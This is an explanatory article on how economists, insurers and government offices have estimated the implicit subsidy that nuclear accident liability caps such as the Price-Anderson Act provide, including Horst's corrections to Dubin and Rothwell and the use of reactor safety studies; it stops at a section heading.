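# Estimates of the subsidy created by nuclear accident liability caps

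## What a liability cap is and how it can act as a subsidy

A nuclear liability cap is a legal limit on the total that a reactor operator, or a country's whole nuclear industry, must pay for the damage an accident does to other people. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless a government chooses to compensate them. Because the operator neither pays for those losses nor insures against them, its costs are lower than under ordinary liability law. Economists call the yearly value of that saving an implicit subsidy. Governments don't pay it out or list it in their budgets, so its size has to be estimated.

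Estimates of the subsidy range from a fraction of a cent per year of household electricity use to more than the price of the electricity itself. No American reactor accident has caused damage to the public beyond the first layer of insurance, so there are no large claims to average. Economists, actuaries and government offices have worked from insurance premiums, engineering models and the few severe accidents abroad. Anyone who wants to value a limit on the liability of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces the same difficulty.

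### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress created the American cap in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. At the time, private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million. The federal government promised another $500 million, and the law capped total liability for one accident at the sum, $560 million. Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and attract private companies that feared enormous claims, according to a draft report to Congress attached to the *Response Sheet* of Christopher Hanson (2021), then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Lawmakers expected the protection to last ten years, according to the economist Anthony Heyes in *Regulation* (2002), a Cato Institute magazine.

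The Price-Anderson Act is in force until December 31, 2065, after a 40-year extension on March 23, 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because a reactor already in the scheme keeps its protection for as long as it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

For a large reactor, ordinary liability insurance covers the first $500 million of any payout. Each site must carry the most that private insurers will sell, which has been $500 million since January 2024. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes every policy. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

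When claims pass $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally. Each owes up to $158,026,000 per reactor, the maximum in force in August 2026 under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* (2026). This payment is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident. Each year they must show the NRC that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or a certified statement of cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay in its place and take a lien on its property. The scheme includes 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1 in California, which has closed but still takes part. The owners of these 95 reactors would together pay up to $15.0 billion, which, added to the first $500 million, makes $15.5 billion available for claims.

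If a court finds that claims may exceed that amount, owners also owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service puts the total including the surcharge at $16.3 billion.

This total changes as the retrospective premium rises with inflation every five years and as reactors join or leave the scheme, each adding or removing about $166 million. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Restarting them would add roughly $500 million. The number of reactors in the accident has an even larger effect. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a release from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, would raise the American limit to $47.8 billion, because every owner would owe three premiums.

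Owners would also pay in installments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting a full assessment would take more than six years and bring in at most $2.3 billion a year. The present value of the industry's share is therefore less than the nominal $15 billion.

Once damages exceed the cap, the operator owes nothing more. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code then requires Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public." The law doesn't specify a source for the money, and it leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners afterwards to recover the cost.

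The federal government does not insure large reactors against losses above the cap. The federal indemnity that began in 1957 now covers only licensees whose required coverage is below $560 million. Large reactors stopped qualifying in November 1982, when the 80th of them received its license and the industry's own funds passed that figure. Losses above today's cap could therefore fall on victims, on taxpayers or, through a later tax, on the industry, and nobody can know the split beforehand. The operator saves the same amount whether victims or taxpayers pay. A later tax on the industry would recover some of that saving, so an estimate that ignores this possibility will be too high.

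In return for the cap, operators must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release, and they owe premiums for accidents at other companies' plants. The cap also protects the firms that design, build and supply reactors. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, believes many of these firms would probably have stayed out of the industry without it. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), likewise told the Department of Energy that contractors would be much less likely to take part without such protection. A subsidy "per reactor" therefore includes the cap's value to all of these firms.

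### Cap, compulsory cover and ability to pay

A legal cap limits what the operator owes. Compulsory cover is the amount the operator must insure or otherwise guarantee, which can be far less than what it owes. The operator's ability to pay is limited to its assets and insurance money, even if it legally owes more. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when an award exceeds what it has.

For large American reactors, the statute caps liability at the amount of cover that owners must provide. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the cap is $560 million, but the owner has to insure only between $4.5 million and $74 million, and the federal government pays the difference. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale, which would need only one policy of up to $74 million.

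Canada also introduced a cap, in 1970. Germany and Switzerland set no legal limit on an operator's liability but require cover for only a fixed sum, which in Germany is 2.5 billion euros. Japan had no cap at the time of the Fukushima accident, and its government still had to provide money. Even without a cap, an operator can escape part of a very large loss through bankruptcy, so some economists compare the American cap with what a bankrupt operator would have paid rather than with payment in full. This choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated subsidy.

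### The subsidy as an expected excess loss

Let L be the damage that one reactor does to other people in one year. In almost every year L is zero. Let C be the cap. The operator escapes whatever part of L lies above C, and the implicit subsidy is the probability-weighted average of that part:

S = E[max(L − C, 0)]

The expression max(L − C, 0) is the amount by which the damage exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The result is the expected excess loss, measured in dollars per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It depends on the probability of accidents, the size of the losses, and the level of the cap.

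If only one kind of accident can happen, with probability p per reactor-year, the formula simplifies to S = p × (L − C). If that accident costs $100 billion and the cap is $16 billion, the excess is $84 billion. The subsidy is then $84,000 per reactor-year if the probability is one in a million, and $8.4 million if it is one in ten thousand.

Converting such sums to cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) makes them comparable with the price of power. A 1-gigawatt reactor that produces 90 percent of its maximum output generates 1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 7.9 billion kWh a year. A subsidy of $1 million per reactor-year is therefore worth about 0.013 cents per kWh. The table applies this conversion to the $100 billion accident. Its last column is for a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year, all from such reactors.

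| Probability per reactor-year | Subsidy per reactor-year | Cents per kWh | Per home per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 | 0.001 | $0.11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 | 0.011 | $1.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million | 0.11 | $10.65 |

None of these comes near the price of electricity. A subsidy of 10 cents per kWh would amount to about $790 million per reactor-year. If the probability of an accident is one in ten thousand per reactor-year, the accident would have to cost nearly $8 trillion to produce a subsidy that large. If the probability is one in a thousand, it would have to cost about $800 billion. An estimate in this range must either assume probabilities and costs of that order or add something to the expected loss, such as the extra amount insurers charge for bearing uncertainty.

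Raising the cap has little effect on the subsidy when the accident is very large. In the example, doubling the cap to $32 billion lowers the subsidy by 19 percent, while choosing between two accident probabilities that both have defenders can change it a hundredfold. The cap matters much more for smaller accidents, and if the loss is $20 billion, the same doubling eliminates the subsidy. The American Nuclear Society cites off-site costs of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, which the NRC compiled from safety studies by reactor owners. This range extends both above and below the cap, and at its low end there is no subsidy because the cap exceeds the loss.

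The formula needs the average excess over the cap, which cannot be calculated from the average loss alone. Suppose that nine accidents in ten cost $10 billion and the tenth costs $100 billion. The average accident costs $19 billion, which is $3 billion above the cap. The average excess is $8.4 billion, because the nine smaller accidents count as zero and do not offset the $84 billion excess from the tenth. All of the subsidy in this example comes from the tail of the distribution, meaning the rarest and largest losses, and for real reactors there is also the least evidence about these losses.

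The cap C is about $16 billion for the industry as a whole, but the company whose reactor fails pays much less. Its insurer pays $500 million, the company owes at most $166 million for each reactor it owns, and the other owners pay the rest. Among similar reactors these transfers roughly cancel, because each owner expects to pay as much for accidents at other plants as the others expect to pay for accidents at its own. So $16 billion is the right cap for estimating the subsidy the industry receives from everyone else. The smaller sum is more relevant to how strongly liability pushes a single company to prevent accidents.

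### Whether protection that has never been used is a subsidy

The formula assigns operators a benefit every year, including years without an accident. Some defenders of the Act reject this. In 2002 Marvin Fertel, a senior vice president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that the price of electricity already includes the cost of Price-Anderson coverage and that "it is not a federal subsidy." Heyes, who quoted the testimony in Regulation, agreed that customers pay for the insurance below the cap, but argued that the subsidy comes from operators not having to buy insurance above it.

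Heyes also disputed the idea that a subsidy exists only once an accident has led to payments above the limit. He wrote that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, it would help him financially whether or not he crashed. This seems right, because protection against a loss has value as long as the loss is possible, and the draft report attached to Hanson's response sheet found that rare accidents could exceed the available funds. The same draft describes the Act's cost to the public as "negligible." That is accurate for money spent so far, but it leaves out the risk that the public has carried. The Department of Energy took the same view as Heyes in a 1992 analysis that he quoted. It noted that the NRC had concluded in 1983, without estimating the subsidy's size, that the limits were significant enough to count as one.

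Heyes attributed the distinction between an "expected" and an "actual" subsidy to the economist Benjamin Zycher, but it does not appear in the letter he cited. That letter first ran in 1992 and was later reposted as *Accounting for Costs and Cost Biases* (Zycher 2005). It makes a different argument that is harder to answer. Zycher began with an example in the style of the economist Ronald Coase, in which sparks from a train destroy $100 worth of corn and preventing them would cost $150. If the railroad and the farmer can bargain freely, the train keeps running whoever holds the legal right, and the right only determines who pays whom. Where bargaining is costly, as it is between a reactor operator and thousands of neighbors, Zycher held that the law should imitate the bargain they would have struck and leave each part of the damage with whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Some households and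 businesses can do that by moving away or never settling near the plant, but full compensation would remove their reason to do so.

Zycher made the argument again in *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (The Hill, 2016), using hurricanes as an analogy. He argued that if nuclear operators bear full liability, people will put too many homes and businesses near reactors, just as people build too much on exposed coasts if the government covers every hurricane loss. He did not claim that the existing limit was the right one. He accepted that operators should face substantial liability and that a badly chosen limit could be worse than none.

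Michael Giberson, in a reader's comment at Econlib (2016), objected that this reasoning would justify a liability limit for just about any risky activity. The reasoning also has two problems in the American case. Zycher conceded that a limit serves no purpose if the government will compensate victims anyway, and the Act raises that prospect by referring to full and prompt compensation. The coastal homeowners in his example also respond to insurance premiums that reflect the danger, but American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near a reactor pays no such premium.

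Even if Zycher were right about efficiency, the calculation would still be valid, because S measures the size of a transfer and he agreed that the cap is "a transfer of wealth." He reserved the word "subsidy" for measures that distort the use of resources. His argument is about whether the transfer does harm, which a figure in dollars per reactor-year cannot show by itself.

Heyes also argued that companies would not spend so much money and political capital on renewing the Act if the subsidy were small. The industry does regard the cap as a precondition for building new reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the free-market American Institute for Economic Research (AIER, 2026) calls the Act "instrumental" in the rise of nuclear power. But this is weaker evidence for a large S than it seems, because a company may pay heavily to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruin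 even when the expected loss is only $84,000 a year. Lobbying shows that the cap is valuable to operators, but not how much of that value is expected loss and how much is relief from a risk that no single company could survive.

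## Estimates inferred from the premiums insurers charge

Insurance premiums are better evidence of the cap's value than lobbying is. A company that insures part of a reactor's liability loses money if it underestimates how often it will have to pay. Several economists have used premiums to infer the odds of small accidents, then extrapolated to the odds of losses above the cap. For the higher American cap that Congress set in 1988, their estimates of the subsidy range from about $3,000 to $22 million per reactor-year. Errors in the calculations account for most of that gap.

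### Denenberg's one accident in 1,700 reactor-years

Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, presented an early version of this method in 1973, at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) sets out the steps. Insurers sold cover in slices and charged less for the higher ones. Expenses took 42 percent of each premium, which left 58 percent for claims. An insurer that covers a $1 million slice pays all of it whenever damage passes the top of the slice. The money left for claims, divided by $1 million, is therefore the yearly chance that damage passes that point.

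| Slice of cover | Premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,724 |

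Denenberg took the last row, rounded to one in 1,700, as the chance of a serious accident. He assumed that such an accident would cost $40 billion, which implies a subsidy of about $23.5 million per reactor-year, according to Horst's University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (2006). The $40 billion came from an Atomic Energy Commission study of the early 1960s and included $17 billion for property, $13.5 billion for 45,000 deaths and $10 billion for 100,000 severe injuries.

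The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from $95 million to $40 billion. Insurers sold no cover above $95 million, so the one-in-1,700 chance applies to accidents at least as large as the top slice of that cover. Denenberg used the same chance for a loss about 400 times larger, which assumes that a catastrophe is no rarer than a moderate accident.

Even for the top slice, the premium rate may not reflect the probability of an accident. Wood noticed that the price stayed at $1,000 per million from $40 million to $95 million of cover, although larger accidents should be rarer. The general manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. If that was a minimum price, the true probability could have been much lower than one in 1,700. Wood also pointed out that the method assumes insurers earn no unusual profit and charge nothing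 for bearing risk, and both assumptions raise the inferred probability. An insurer that sells cover at this price expects accidents to be rarer than one in 1,700, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on the insurer's own estimate.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 allowed a rough test of the odds implied by premiums. Insurers settled the damage claims for $25 million, after American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years. The premiums implied that an accident of that size would happen once in 1,060 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 implied once in 33,000. Wood concluded that the insurers had been closer. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years is about 38 percent at the insurers' odds and 1.5 percent at the study's. This is decent evidence that premiums were a fair guide to the risk of a $25 million accident, but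 it provides little information about the risk of a $10 billion one.

In 1975 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, also used premiums to estimate what the insurance would cost without the liability limit. Its estimate was $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor a year in 2001 dollars, according to *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy*, a campaign factsheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council. The lower figure applied where several reactors shared a site. The office assumed that insurers would refund two-thirds of the premiums after ten years without an accident.

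### Dubin and Rothwell's curve

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) tried to avoid treating every accident size as equally likely. They drew a curve showing the probability of each size of loss and fitted it using one fact about small accidents and one about the worst case.

The evidence on small accidents came from insurance premiums. In 1984 operators paid an average of $0.4 million per reactor for cover of damage between $1 million and $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell used 70 percent of this, $280,000, as their estimate of the insurers' expected claims, because operators could get back 70 percent of their premiums after ten years without off-site losses.

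For the worst case, they used a 1985 NRC assessment that put the probability of an accident causing $10 billion of off-site property damage at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. The assessment left out deaths and illness.

Between these points they assumed a log-logistic curve. If L is the damage in millions of 1985 dollars, the chance that it exceeds some amount x is

P(L > x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln x))

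In this formula, a sets how frequent accidents are overall, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. For large x, the formula is very close to e^(−a) × x^(−b). If b is 1.24, for example, a loss ten times larger is about 17 times rarer. The choice of curve has some engineering support. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) explained that the logarithm of the damage follows a logistic distribution in models where a serious accident needs a sequence of independent failures.

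These two facts determine a and b. The subsidy is then the expected loss between the cap and the $10 billion worst case. Dubin and Rothwell estimated it at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion.

### The misread policy and the missing factor

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misunderstood the insurance. The policy paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only if total damage was between $1 million and $160 million. Under their assumption, the insurer would owe nothing after a $1 billion accident, when it would actually owe $160 million.

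The $280,000 premium therefore has to cover the insurer's share of catastrophes as well as small accidents, so it implies a lower probability of catastrophe. Using the correct reading of the policy, Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the subsidy at $13.3 million per reactor-year before the amendments and $2.3 million after them. The original estimates were too high by a factor of four to ten.

Horst then found that both papers had mistakenly left a factor out of the probability formula. The logistic formula gives probability per unit of Q, where Q = a + b ln L, but the subsidy calculation requires probability per million dollars of damage. Converting one to the other requires multiplying by b/L, the rate at which Q changes with L. At a loss of $10 billion and with b at 1.24, b/L is 0.000124, so omitting it overstates the density there by a factor of about 8,000.

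With the factor restored, Horst got a = 2.612 and b = 1.241, and the subsidy fell to $33,000 per reactor-year before the amendments and $3,000 after them. A calculator is enough to check this. The expected loss in a layer is the area under the curve P(L > x) between its lower and upper ends. For a layer from the cap C to the ceiling D, that area is approximately

e^(−a) × (C^(1−b) − D^(1−b)) / (b − 1)

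Here e^(−2.612) is 0.0734. With C = 560 and D = 10,000, C^(−0.241) is 0.2176 and D^(−0.241) is 0.1086. Their difference, 0.1090, divided by 0.241 is 0.452, and multiplying by 0.0734 gives 0.033 million dollars, or $33,000. With C = 7,153, the later cap in millions of 1985 dollars, the same steps give 0.0028, or about $3,000. The curve also matches the two facts it has to fit, which are expected claims of $0.28 million in the insured layer and an 8 in 10 million chance of damage above $10 billion.

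The slip also explains the published figures. Suppose that the curve still has to match the NRC's probability at $10 billion, but that its density lacks b/L. Over the relevant range the density is then about

8 × 10^(−7) × (10,000 / L)^b

Under Dubin and Rothwell's reading of the policy, the premium implies that b is about 0.70. Integrating L times this density from the cap to $10 billion gives $60 million for the old cap and $22 million for the new one, exactly their results. The match suggests that they made another error, since this calculation counts the full cost of each accident above the cap instead of only the excess.

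Under the corrected reading, the premium condition becomes roughly 1.28 / (1 − b) = 0.28, so b is about −3.6. Counting only the excess over the cap, the subsidy comes to $13.4 million and $2.3 million, almost exactly what Heyes and Liston-Heyes published. But a negative b makes larger accidents more likely than smaller ones. On this curve, a $9 billion accident is about 2,500 times as probable as a $1 billion one, which they can't have intended. The agreement in all four figures leaves little doubt that Horst found the main fault.

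The model remains unrealistic even with the arithmetic corrected. Horst's corrected curve implies a 6.8 percent chance per reactor-year of an accident with more than $1 million of off-site damage. At that rate, the 110 reactors operating in the United States in 1991 would have had seven or eight such accidents a year, which Horst thought implausible given the industry's record. The premium itself is part of the problem. An insurer that expects to pay $280,000 a year per reactor, and never more than $160 million per accident, must expect an accident at least once every 571 reactor-years, regardless of the curve's shape.

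Horst therefore rebuilt the premium from its parts: expected claims, 42 percent for overhead and profit, and the discounted value of refunds that insurers expected to pay after ten safe years. This cut the implied accident rate to 2.5 percent but left the subsidy nearly unchanged, at $28,000 under the old cap and $3,000 under the new one. In another version, he assumed an accident rate of 0.057 percent, close to Denenberg's figure. With fewer small accidents, large ones had to account for more of the premium, which raised the subsidy to $239,000 under the old cap but left it at $3,000 under the new one.

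The later figure barely changes because the NRC's estimate largely determines it. Only about $2.85 billion lies between the 1988 cap and the $10 billion ceiling, and each curve has to fall to a probability of nearly one in a million at the ceiling. Multiplying $2.85 billion by one in a million gives $2,850. The premium therefore has almost no effect on this figure, although the method was supposed to be based on it.

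### What happens when the worst case is larger

Ten billion dollars was a low figure for a worst case that might also kill or injure people. Horst repeated the calculation with an arbitrary worst case of $500 billion to see how much the worst-case figure affected the result. All amounts in the table are in 1985 dollars per reactor-year.

| Horst's version | Worst case | b | Subsidy before 1988 | Subsidy after 1988 |
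|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with b/L restored | $10 billion | 1.241 | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Refunds included | $10 billion | 1.128 | $28,000 | $3,000 |
| Refunds included | $500 billion | 0.699 | $1.16 million | $0.96 million |
| Accident rate fixed at 0.057% | $10 billion | 2.448 | $239,000 | $3,000 |
| Accident rate fixed at 0.057% | $500 billion | 1.309 | $5.11 million | $3.24 million |

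Raising the worst-case loss to $500 billion increases the later subsidy from $3,000 to between about $1 million and $3 million. Horst kept the NRC's probability of 8 in 10 million but attached it to the larger loss and refitted the curves. Most of the increase comes from this refitting, which made smaller catastrophes much more likely. The chance of damage above $10 billion rose from one in 1.25 million to about one in 81,000 in the version with refunds, and to about one in 9,200 in the version with a fixed accident rate. If the first curve in the table stays the same and only the ceiling rises to $500 billion, the later subsidy is about $23,000.

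In the third row, b is below 1, which makes the average loss infinite unless the analyst sets a ceiling on losses. For large losses, the expected value of a layer depends on D^(1−b), where D is the ceiling. If b is above 1, this term shrinks as D grows, and the total approaches a finite sum, which is about $36,000 for the first curve. If b is below 1, the term grows without limit, because losses become rarer as they get larger, but too slowly to offset their size. With b at 0.699, every tenfold increase in the ceiling doubles D^(1−b). A ceiling of $5 trillion would raise the $0.96 million to about $2.3 million. Data on small accidents cannot show where to set the ceiling.

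Horst found similar results when he replaced the log-logistic curve with a Pareto distribution, another standard curve for rare large losses. The choice of curve therefore matters less than the point that fixes its upper end, which comes from an engineering estimate. The insurers never priced anything near that point.

### The same method in Canada

Canada's Nuclear Liability Act of 1970 limited an operator's liability to C$75 million. Heyes and Heyes (2000), in *An empirical analysis of the Nuclear Liability Act (1970) in Canada*, applied the same method to that cap, using a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, whose owner paid C$125,000 for insurance in 1995. They subtracted 30 percent for the insurer's costs and profit, which left C$87,500 for claims.

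Experts disagreed about the probability of the worst accident at a reactor of this type and the damage it would cause. Published probabilities ranged from less than one in a million to more than one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and damage estimates from C$1 billion to C$100 billion. Heyes and Heyes calculated the subsidy for ten combinations of probability and damage. They added the insurer's 30 percent markup back in, assuming that an operator without the cap could buy the extra cover at the same markup. The results are in 1995 Canadian dollars per reactor-year and in cents per kWh.

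| Worst-case damage | Probability 1 in 1,000,000 | Probability 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.67 million (0.01¢) | C$1.37 million (0.02¢) |
| C$10 billion | C$14.7 million (0.25¢) | C$16.3 million (0.29¢) |
| C$20 billion | C$31.4 million (0.54¢) | C$33.4 million (0.58¢) |
| C$40 billion | C$64.9 million (1.12¢) | C$69.6 million (1.20¢) |
| C$100 billion | C$164 million (2.83¢) | C$208 million (3.58¢) |

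Six of the ten results are below 1 cent, and none reaches 4 cents. The economists concluded that nuclear power compared well with other fuels, since a 1992 study had put the uncompensated damage from Ontario's coal plants at 3.5 cents per kWh.

In the table's C$10 billion row, making the worst accident ten times as likely raises the subsidy by only 11 percent, while doubling its cost roughly doubles the subsidy. A premium component of C$87,500 for C$75 million of cover is equivalent to a one-in-857 chance of a C$75 million accident. Applied to C$10 billion, that chance gives an expected damage of C$11.7 million, close to the published C$10.4 million to C$11.5 million. The rows for C$20 billion and C$40 billion fit just as well. In effect, the curve applied the insurer's odds for a C$75 million accident to the worst case, as Denenberg had done, and the experts' probabilities barely changed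 the result.

The missing b/L would produce this, although Horst corrected only the American figures. Solving the two Canadian conditions with the complete formula gives an expected excess loss of about C$58,000 per reactor-year for a C$10 billion accident with a probability of one in a million. The published figure for that case is C$10.3 million, so the Canadian results are unlikely to be good estimates even on their own assumptions.

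### Whether insurers know the odds

Even a correct calculation depends on the insurers having judged the risk well. Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the American correction and the Canadian study, later doubted that they had. In Regulation, he compared the method to inferring a shopper's taste in fruit from what the shopper buys, which works because the shopper knows something the observer doesn't. The nuclear calculations likewise rely on someone inside the insurance company knowing the real odds of each size of accident. Heyes thought nobody did, a situation he called "symmetric ignorance."

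He described both American estimates as unreliable at best. He thought the true subsidy could be ten times his own result, and he did not believe his figure was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's. By 2002, Geoffrey Rothwell had also written that it was time to reexamine the approach.

Wood defends premiums on the grounds that insurers profit when they guess correctly and lose money when they guess wrong. Insurers also consider a plant's size and the people and property around it when they set a price. This defense is reasonable for the small accidents they cover, and Three Mile Island gives it some support. It fails for large accidents because an insurer whose payout stops at a fixed sum loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $500 billion, so it has no reason to work out which is right.

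Premiums alone provide little information about losses above the liability cap. Insurers currently charge about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If 70 percent of the premium is expected claims, they expect to pay $770,000 a year. The annual chance of an accident causing more than $500 million of damage then can't exceed one in 650, because at that rate payouts for such accidents would account for all the expected claims. At that rate, the expected loss above a $16 billion cap would be zero if none of these accidents cost more than $16 billion, and about $129 million per reactor-year, or 1.6 cents per kWh, if they all cost $100 billion. The premium is compatible with both results, so narrowing the estimate requires information from other sources.

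Heyes's conversion to cents per kWh also needs care. He wrote in *Regulation* that his and Liston-Heyes's analysis suggested a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents, which for a 1-gigawatt reactor would be $158 million to $237 million per reactor-year. Their $2.3 million comes to 0.03 cents for the same reactor, and the earlier $13.3 million to 0.17 cents. He may have misplaced the decimal point by two places, or he may have had the highest Canadian results in mind.

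In the same article he gave his personal view that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents. Even the bottom of this range, about $39 million per reactor-year, is 17 times his published estimate for the 1988 cap. He offered no calculation for the range, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

### How courts, Congress and campaigners used the figures

The earliest and highest estimates were repeated most widely. In 1992 the Energy Information Administration, the statistical office of the Department of Energy, cited Dubin and Rothwell in *Federal Energy Subsidies* for a subsidy of $74.3 million per reactor before the 1988 amendments and $27.7 million after them. These amounts are about a quarter higher than those in Dubin and Rothwell's abstract, perhaps because of inflation. The office multiplied $27.7 million by 110 reactors to get $3 billion a year, which is half a cent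 for each of the 613 billion kWh the reactors generated in 1991. Horst's estimate of $3,000 per reactor would give a national total of about $330,000.

In the mid-1990s a group that included the City of Toronto challenged Canada's liability cap in court. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified that the cap was a subsidy. When a lawyer asked how large it was, he said he and his co-author had made no estimate for Canada and cited Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million per reactor-year. He said this was equivalent to roughly half the capital cost of a reactor. At Horst's corrected value, the same protection would be worth $120,000 over forty years.

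The court also heard that the Canadian subsidy could be as high as 12 to 16 cents per kWh, according to Heyes and Heyes. For a 1-gigawatt reactor, that would be roughly C$950 million to C$1.26 billion a year. The estimate can't have come from the $22 million, which is only about 0.28 cents per kWh. The challenge eventually failed.

When Congress debated renewing the Price-Anderson Act around 2002, the estimates by Dubin and Rothwell and by Heyes and Liston-Heyes were the only ones that witnesses offered, as far as Heyes knew. According to Horst, Anna Aurilio of the consumer group PIRG used the results to testify against the cap, while Rothwell used them to support the Act. The Safe Energy Communication Council stated in a factsheet that the subsidy was $3.05 billion a year for the industry, or $32 million per reactor in 2001 dollars. It didn't mention the correction that Heyes and Liston-Heyes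 had published in 1998.

Koplow's *Nuclear Power* (2011), a subsidy inventory written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, relied on Heyes's article in *Regulation*. Koplow gave Heyes's range as 0.5 to 2.5 cents per kWh, but the article's range was 0.5 to 30 cents. He called the values indicative and used 0.1 to 2.5 cents in his own totals. He valued the low end at $800 million a year, which makes the high end about $20 billion.

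Koplow put all continuing subsidies to existing investor-owned reactors at 0.74 to 4.16 cents per kWh. The liability cap accounts for 60 percent of the upper total, or 2.5 cents. No premium-based calculation for the United States supports a figure that high. Even Dubin and Rothwell's uncorrected estimate of $60 million, for a cap that Congress had already replaced, works out to less than 0.8 cents per kWh.

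## Estimates built from reactor safety studies

Reactor engineers study the very large accidents that insurers have no reason to price. Their models, known as safety studies or probabilistic risk assessments, start from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators and end with the harm to people and property outside the plant. These models can supply the probability and cost of a very large accident, which premiums cannot.

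Subsidy estimates based on these models are low. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at $600,000 per reactor-year. The figures in a 2026 study for a Swiss business federation work out to between 700 and 7,000 francs a year for a new reactor.

### From a broken part to a damage claim

A full safety study has three levels, and the results of each feed into the next, as the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page explains. The first level begins with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. For each failure, they draw a fault tree, which traces it to individual parts and actions. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the branches that end in a damaged core.

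The second level follows the accident from the damaged core to the outside air. It models the cooling systems and the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to estimate the frequency, size and timing of each kind of release. The third level adds weather, population, evacuation and land use to estimate early deaths, later cancers, and the cost of relocation, decontamination and lost property. Only a study that includes this third level can be used to value the liability cap.

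An example with invented numbers shows how these models produce very small probabilities. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 50 years. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts, so both fail once in 10,000. In one case out of five, operators do not restore power before the core melts. The containment then fails one time in ten, and the wind blows toward a large city a quarter of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of one in 100 million per year. If the accident costs $500 billion, this sequence adds $5,000 a year to the expected loss. A real study adds up many such sequences.

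### What the models leave out

Multiplying the probabilities of the two generator failures is correct only if the failures are independent. If one failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 1,700 attempts, and the whole sequence becomes six times as likely. Safety studies include terms for shared causes, but analysts have few such failures from which to estimate them.

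The failures at Fukushima had a shared cause of this kind. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami damaged many of the generators and some of the backup batteries. Three cores melted to some degree. Japan's rules at the time apparently contained no guidance on tsunamis, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, the NRC's 2021 report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues.

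Reactor safety studies usually leave out deliberate attacks. The NRC's newest study excludes terrorism and sabotage, as Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues (2022) state in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*. Reactor liability insurance does cover terrorism, and several companies left the American insurance pool after September 11, 2001, because they were worried about this risk. Subsidy estimates that rely on safety studies therefore omit a kind of loss that operators would need to insure against.

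The model itself may also be wrong. Suppose a study puts the probability of a catastrophe at 3 in 100 million per reactor-year, but there is a 1 percent chance that it left something out and the true figure is one in 10,000. Weighting the two possibilities gives about one in a million, which is 34 times the study's result. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the study is wrong. The smaller the calculated probability, the more the expected loss depends on how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

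### The Congressional Budget Office's $600,000

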